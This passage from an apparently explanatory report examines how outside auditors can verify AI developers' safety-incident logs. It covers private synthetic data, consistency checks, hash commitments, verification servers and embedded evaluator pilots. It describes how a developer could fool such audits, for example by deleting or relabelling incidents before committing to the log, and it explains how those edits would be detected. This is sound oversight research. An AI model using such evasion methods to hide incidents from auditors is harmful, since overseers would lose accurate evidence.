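2. Estimate the averages from the real log with differential privacy, for example by adding noise.
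3. Give every candidate a weight, with no weight negative and a total of one, so that the weighted averages come as close as possible to the noisy ones.
4. Draw artificial records at random according to the weights.

In the safeguard example, the candidates are the four combinations of the two yes-or-no columns. The closest achievable counts to 5, 8 and 30 are all 14.3, which implies that an incident occurred whenever the safeguard was off and never when it was on. The real log had 6 sessions with neither the safeguard nor an incident, and 3 incidents with the safeguard on. Fitting possible records doesn't recover the information lost to the noise, and here it produces a false finding that would look very convincing.

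The method's error has five sources: features that the chosen averages don't capture, the privacy noise, gaps in the list of candidates, imperfect fitting, and the random draw in the last step. For ordinary moments, making the error from the draw no larger than the privacy error could take about 1.7 billion artificial records for a log of 200,000 sessions, with the same ε and δ as before. An auditor can skip the draw and run a weighted regression on the candidates instead.

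How fast the privacy error shrinks depends on what the artificial data should preserve. For eight columns scaled to run from −1 to 1, with ε = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates give:

| What the artificial data should preserve | Rate for d columns | 200,000 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments up to a fixed order | 1/(nε) | 0.000005 | 0.02 |
| Average outputs of simple neural networks | (nε)^(−(d+3)/(2d)), for d ≥ 3 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
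| The distribution along an average direction | (nε)^(−(d+1)/(2d)) | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Averages of all functions that change gradually | (nε)^(−1/d) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The last row comes from earlier methods. For the other three rows, Ding and colleagues proved that no private method can do much better. An auditor who needs only matching moments therefore gets much more accuracy for the same privacy than one who wants realistic data for any purpose. For 50 incidents, though, even the best rate gives an error of 0.02 before including the constants, which are likely to make it several times larger.

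They also cite a result that seems to threaten the whole approach. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient private algorithm can produce, for every yes-or-no dataset, artificial yes-or-no records that approximately preserve all the two-way tables (the counts for each pair of columns). "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some power of the number of rows and columns.

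This result does not apply to real-valued artificial records. Adding noise to a Gram matrix, repairing its eigenvalues and running the Cholesky method are all fast, and the resulting records match the repaired moments exactly. Finding zeros and ones that match is hard. The auditor needs them to count sessions and for the outcome of a logistic regression, but not for a linear regression. The difficulty hardly arises in a log with few columns. Ten yes-or-no columns have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can list as candidates, but 60 columns have about 10¹⁸, which is too many to list.

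### When the secret is an average

Differential privacy hides each record's contribution so that people can safely publish facts about the whole dataset. A developer may worry more about revealing those facts than about revealing single records. Suppose attackers got past a safeguard in 10,000 of the 200,000 sessions. If the added noise had a standard deviation of 48, readers of the release could still put the success rate between 4.95% and 5.05%. They could also estimate quite accurately how long an unreleased model's sessions last. Competitors would therefore learn most of what they wanted to know, but the auditor could not tell whether a rare type of incident had happened 50 times or never.

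More noise doesn't solve this, because noise large enough to hide a fact from competitors also hides it from the auditor. The developer can sometimes leave the sensitive averages out instead. A table of correlations and the number of rows are enough to test every slope in a linear regression. In the five-record example from earlier, the slope is 0.8 and its standard error is 0.346, a ratio of 2.31. The same ratio follows from the correlation of 0.8 and the five records:

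0.8 × √(5 − 2) / √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.31

The auditor could then establish that severity rises with autonomy, and by how many standard deviations, without learning the average of either. The correlations still reveal some information about averages. For example, no session uses both version B and version C, so the correlation between their columns depends only on each version's share of the sessions.

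Correlations would not help if the developer's claim were about a rate, such as "fewer than one session in 1,000 led to an incident". They also would not satisfy a developer that wants to keep the direction of an effect secret. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment concerned evidence of this general kind, about how fast its research was moving. Anyone who checks such a claim has to learn something about the aggregate, so the developer can only choose who checks it and what they may repeat.

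## How can the auditor check the statistics, and when is another form of access better?

The biggest weakness of moment matching as an audit method is that the audited company computes the numbers. The artificial log inherits every error in them, whether accidental or deliberate, and there are at least four ways for errors to get in:

- The developer makes an arithmetic mistake, such as using the wrong divisor or swapping two columns.
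- Records go missing, for example because a filter removes crashed sessions, including some in which an incident caused the crash.
- The definition of an incident is a convenient one that leaves out conduct an outsider would count.
- Some events never enter the log, because no monitor covered the deployment or the monitor missed them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives monitoring coverage as an example of a risk factor outside the model. Statistics computed from a log can't reveal this coverage either. Of the four problems, only arithmetic mistakes are likely to be detectable from the moments.

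### Checks on the statistics alone

The auditor can check that the covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because a negative eigenvalue would mean that some weighted sum of the columns has a negative variance, which is impossible. For example, a developer might report correlations of 0.9 between autonomy and tool calls, 0.9 between autonomy and severity, and 0.2 between tool calls and severity. Each is plausible alone, but if all three columns are scaled to a variance of 1, tool calls plus severity minus 1.5 times autonomy would have a variance of −0.75. The eigenvalues are 2.38, 0.80 and −0.18, so no log could have these correlations. With the other two at 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. An honest developer can also fail this check because of missing values, as explained earlier.

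If the release includes third and fourth moments, each column's kurtosis must be at least its squared skewness plus one. Skewness is the average of Z³, where Z is a record's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The variance of Z² − (skewness × Z) is kurtosis − 1 − skewness², and a variance can't be negative. If tool calls have a skewness of 3, the minimum kurtosis is 10, so a kurtosis of 8 is impossible. Some software reports "excess" kurtosis, which is 3 lower, so an excess of 8 would mean a kurtosis of 11, which passes. In yes-or-no columns, kurtosis equals the minimum exactly. For the incident flag in the invented log of 200,000 sessions, the squared skewness is 3,997 and the kurtosis is 3,998.

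The auditor can check the reported mean of a yes-or-no column, because the mean times the number of rows must be a whole number. In a test suite with 37 runs, an incident rate of 0.28 is impossible, since 10 incidents would give 0.27 and 11 would give 0.30. In a log of 200,000 sessions, the check works only on unrounded figures, because every rate with two decimal places corresponds to a whole number of sessions.

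Joint counts must also fit their totals. If 30 of the 37 runs had network access and 12 had an incident, at least five runs had both, because only seven lacked network access. The auditor can recover the joint count from the covariance. A covariance of −0.159 would give

36 × (−0.159) + 30 × 12 / 37 = 4

which is too few. The eigenvalue check would miss this error, because the implied correlation of −0.84 is possible for columns that aren't limited to yes or no.

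All of these checks test whether some log could have the reported moments. A developer can therefore pass them by editing the log first and then computing the moments correctly. Suppose versions B and C each ran about 60,000 sessions, with 20 incidents for B and 30 for C, and the developer deletes 20 of C's incidents. C's odds of an incident then fall from 1.5 times B's to half of B's, but the statistics remain consistent because they accurately describe the edited log. Building several artificial logs from different random numbers doesn't reveal the deletion, since they all share the edited moments.

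### Committing to the log

A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from changing its log undetected after committing to it. The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The developer sends the auditor the hash of its log before learning the auditor's questions, so any later change to the log will produce a different hash.

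To be able to reveal single rows, the developer hashes each row separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one string is left. Proving that a row belongs to a log of 200,000 takes 18 additional hashes. The developer must also attach a secret random number to each row before hashing it, or an outsider could guess a row's contents, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

The auditor or a third party has to receive the hash when it is made. In *AuditLock*, a protocol for testing synthetic data, Opoku and Banahene (2026) wrote down their rules and hashed them before opening their test records, but they kept the ledger on their own computer and submitted it to a public timestamping service only after the tests. The ledger entries for locking the design and starting the final stage are at most eight seconds apart, so readers have to take the order on trust, as they acknowledge.

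Even a well-timed commitment doesn't show that the log was complete. A developer that expects questions about version C could delete incidents before hashing anything. Daily commitments would make this harder, because an employee would have to decide to omit an incident before anyone knew which comparisons an auditor would make. If reviewers later reclassified a session, the developer would record the change in a new dated row.

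### Running the auditor's code and reading sessions

The moments also have to come from the committed log. The auditor can write the program that computes them, and the developer can run it while the auditor watches. The program should start by hashing its input and comparing the result with the commitment. This procedure catches most arithmetic mistakes by the developer. Auditors make mistakes too, so both sides should be able to read the code. An earlier release of the AuditLock software used a variance term a quarter of the correct size. In one simulation, its intervals missed the true value in 18.6% of runs, when they should have missed it at most 5% of the time.

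A program that adds up columns can't detect a session wrongly marked as uneventful. Somebody has to read transcripts, and the auditor should pick them at random after the developer has committed to the log. If 1% of the rows were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one bad row 95% of the time. But if the developer had relabelled 20 incidents as uneventful, a sample of that size would contain at least one of them only 3% of the time. The auditor would have to read about 28,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one.

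It makes more sense to read all the confirmed incidents and take the rest of the sample from the riskiest sessions. If 15 of the 20 relabelled incidents were among the 2,000 longest sessions with network access, an auditor who read 300 of those sessions at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one.

Deleted sessions can't appear in any sample from the log. To find them, the auditor has to start from another source, such as billing records, and look up each session in the log. Incidents that outsiders already know about, for example from customers' complaints or the developer's reports to regulators, are especially useful to look up, because the log is incomplete if any are missing.

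Sometimes the transcripts no longer exist. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention from business customers who want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Eligible OpenAI customers can get zero data retention, which means the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. An auditor who arrives three months after an incident may find a row for it in the log but no transcript.

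### Verification servers

A verification server lets analysts check how far a result from synthetic data is from the result from the real data. Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues (2018), in *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification*, tested this approach on the personnel records of 3.5 million US federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They generated a synthetic workforce, used it to estimate pay gaps between racial groups, and sent the estimates for verification. They then ran the same regressions on the real records.

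The server doesn't return the real coefficient. The analyst asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a group earns at least 1% less than comparable white employees. The server splits the employees into 50 random parts, runs the regression in each and counts how often the answer is yes. It then adds noise for differential privacy and returns a number between 0 and 1. The gaps are differences in the logarithm of pay, so −0.02 means about 2% less:

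| Group | Synthetic gap | Server's answer | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native men | −0.006 | 0.76 | −0.019 |
| Asian men | −0.028 | 0.99 | −0.040 |
| Black men | −0.021 | 0.99 | −0.036 |
| Hispanic men | −0.014 | 0.99 | −0.029 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native women | −0.009 | 0.97 | −0.027 |
| Asian women | −0.011 | 0.42 | −0.010 |
| Black women | 0.000 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
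| Hispanic women | −0.013 | 0.99 | −0.021 |

The answers correctly showed which gaps exceeded 1%, including two that the synthetic data had put below 1%. An answer near 0.5, like the one for Asian women, suggests that the real value is close to the threshold.

The server also exposed a false trend in the synthetic data, where Black women's pay seemed to catch up with white women's after 2000. A query to the server about whether it had caught up returned 0.14. In the real records, Black women went from earning 0.3% more than comparable white women in 1988 to earning about 1.4% less in 2011.

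This method would work poorly for rare incidents. Splitting the invented log into 50 parts would leave an average of one incident in each, and about 36% of the parts would have none, so a logistic regression would fail on those parts. Barrientos and colleagues acknowledge that small samples cause such problems and suggest reporting how many parts failed. Privacy also limits the number of queries. Barrientos and colleagues used ε = 1 for each query and made 16 queries about each sex, which adds up to ε = 16 for any one employee.

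A verification server can detect bad synthetic data, but it doesn't protect the auditor from a dishonest data holder. A developer that runs the server on its own log could return false answers as easily as it could supply false moments. Even an honestly run server would have nothing to correct in a linear regression on moment-matched data. It would be more useful for logistic regressions with continuous predictors, or for questions about extreme values.

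Barrientos and colleagues also discuss skipping verification. For some of its synthetic products, the US Census Bureau runs users' code on the underlying confidential data and checks the output before releasing it. Staff have to do this by hand, and there is no provable limit on the total leakage. But someone who wants the real result regardless of the verification result would need fewer queries this way.

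### Testing synthetic data against a fixed standard

AuditLock verifies synthetic data with a test whose rules are fixed in advance. The data holder first decides what the synthetic data are for and what error tolerance to allow. It then trains one prediction model on the synthetic data and another on real data, and compares their errors on real records it had set aside. The measure is the Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). A synthetic dataset passes only if the difference between the two models' losses, plus a margin for chance, is within the tolerance.

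The test also includes a deliberately bad dataset, which draws each column independently and so destroys all relationships between columns. If it doesn't clearly fail, the test counts as uninformative. A second real sample shows whether a perfect generator could pass. These were the results:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Census Bureau survey records from Pennsylvania and Illinois, and telescope readings | Survey records from Ohio and Georgia, each with two prediction models |
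| Tolerance | 0.020 | 0.010 or 0.015 |
| Bad dataset clearly failed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Second real sample passed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Gaussian copula passed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Columns drawn separately for each outcome passed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Learned generators passed | 1 of 18 | 0 of 24 |

The 24 learned results come from 12 datasets, each tested with both prediction models. A Gaussian copula, the tested method most similar to moment matching, reproduces each column's own distribution and links the columns through correlations. Its success suggests that simple summaries can preserve a lot of information, at least for predictions on survey data. However, Opoku and Banahene rounded each tolerance up to the next 0.005, and without the rounding no synthetic dataset would have passed in round 2. The learned generators ran at default settings with only 4,000 training rows. Both types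 passed an earlier test with 16,000 rows, although the researchers had already looked at those test records.

Tolerances of this size would be far too loose for rare incidents. A model that gives every session in the invented log the same 0.025% chance of an incident has a Brier loss of 0.00025, so even the bad dataset would pass with a tolerance of 0.010. The design would at least expose the problem, because the bad dataset is supposed to fail. Opoku and Banahene excluded two earlier cases, on bank marketing and diabetes patients, because the bad dataset passed.

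They also show why nobody should reuse a set of test records indefinitely. In their simulations, an analyst knew which 400 records were in the set, but not their yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst could reconstruct every outcome from exact averages given in reply to 240 well-chosen questions. Heavy rounding or added noise almost always prevented this. Moment matching avoids this problem because the developer answers only once.

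*A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different risk, which is that a generator may use more of the real data than the two sides agreed. A "generator card" lists the statistics the generator may use. The data holder builds two input datasets that share those statistics but otherwise differ as much as possible, runs the generator repeatedly on both and compares the outputs. A preliminary run identifies the kind of difference the generator seems most sensitive to.

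They tried this on about 570,000 records from the 2011 census of England and Wales, with ten runs per input. For generators that used only the agreed statistics, the p-values were between 0.47 and 0.95, so the test found no sign of a difference. For generators that used undisclosed extra statistics, the p-values were below 10⁻³². Passing the test doesn't prove that a generator used only the agreed statistics, since it may leak information in a way the test didn't check.

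The framework protects the data holder and assumes that the agreed statistics are true, so it doesn't help an auditor who distrusts the developer's numbers. Moment-matched records would pass its test anyway, because the program that makes them never sees the real rows. The test would be more useful to a developer that had trained a generator on its log and wanted to know what the output reveals about the log.

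### Other routes to the same records

| Route | What the auditor can ask | What the developer reveals | Whom the auditor must trust | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching | Mainly regressions on agreed columns | The agreed statistics, once | The developer, for every number | Tested on hospital data, proposed for safety logs |
| Remote execution of the auditor's code | Whatever the developer approves | The approved outputs | The developer, for the data | Piloted |
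| Language model in secure hardware | Questions about transcripts as well as tables | As little as one yes or no per run | The developer for the data, and the hardware and model | Working prototype |
| Private Safety Processing | Nothing directly | No customer content; OpenAI itself sees only alerts | OpenAI and its customers | Tests with early customers announced in August |
| Learned generator | Many questions, with unknown error | Whatever the generator absorbed from the rows | The developer, for the data and the training | Tested on census data, untested on safety logs |
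| Supervised access | Anything in the records the developer opens | The records, to a few approved people | The developer, to open the right records | Pilots at OpenAI, starting with one in early December |

Remote execution has been tried outside AI safety. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of software by OpenMined, a nonprofit. In 2023 the video platform Dailymotion took part in a pilot for the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. Dailymotion uploaded data on how strongly its algorithm recommended each video, and gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. It then reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. Without ever seeing that data, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

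The other trial involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It used a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that issues certificates showing which program ran. The institute could test a model without seeing its weights, and Anthropic couldn't see the test questions. The trial used GPT-2 and public biology questions, so nothing in it was secret. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work. A safety log of 200,000 rows is far smaller, so it shouldn't need that work.

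In both trials, the owner could veto any question. Protection against an owner that deletes logs before an audit was still only planned. An enclave can prove that the agreed program ran on the file it received, but not that the file is complete.

A prototype from 2026 puts an open-weight language model inside such an enclave. Both sides sign a plan that sets out the inputs, the steps and the permitted output. Because the model can read transcripts, an auditor could apply their own definition of an incident instead of the developer's. Neither moments nor ordinary code run on a finished table allows this. But the developer still supplies the transcripts, and it could experiment on its own copy of the model until it found text that makes the model give a wrong answer. One remedy is for a human evaluator with wider access to return periodically and check that the enclave receives data from the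 real systems. The prototype has run example plans from start to finish, but nobody has yet reported using it for an actual audit.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sounds similar but is for the company's own monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for misuse across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, not what the customer wrote. The company was testing this with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout in September. It could make an outside audit harder, because OpenAI would have a log of alerts but couldn't show anyone the sessions behind them unless the customers agreed.

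Learned generators offer realistic records and no need to choose moments in advance, but their errors are hard to predict. Houssiau and colleagues trained a model to predict people's health status from census data. Trained on real records, it was 44% accurate. Trained on records from PATEGAN, a neural-network generator, it seemed 46% accurate when tested on more synthetic records, but managed only 21% on real ones. Generators restricted to two-way tables supported about 43% to 44% on real records. (They had an easier job, since they modelled only the seven columns that the task needed.)

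Supervised access is developing fastest. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo proposes that evaluators test developers' safety claims one by one, which would suit an audit of a safety log. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the limits of its work.

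Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff may review selected alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this falls short of employee-level access, but its staff will be able to read individual transcripts, which an auditor given only moments cannot do.

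### When moment matching is worth using

Moment matching is practical because it takes one exchange and no special infrastructure. A company lawyer can read all 45 numbers for the invented log before the company releases them. Any number of auditors can then analyse the same release, check each other's work and try regressions that the developer would have refused to run. No other route combines these advantages. Remote execution lets the developer see every question, and supervised access is open only to the few people the developer approves.

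An auditor who can run code on the real log hardly needs artificial records. The code can produce robust standard errors, residual plots and exact logistic regressions, all of which are difficult or impossible with a short list of moments. Artificial records would still help with debugging the code, but they don't need accurate moments for that, and Dailymotion used mock data for this purpose. Without access to run code on the real log, the auditor has no good way to verify the moments. The access that would make moment matching trustworthy therefore usually allows a better analysis too.

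The difficulty is smaller when different people do the two jobs. An embedded evaluator could check a sample of sessions, run the program that computes the moments and certify the result. Outsiders without access could then rerun the analysis. But the developer would have to let the evaluator publish the moments, and under terms like Transluce's, OpenAI could ask for them to be redacted.
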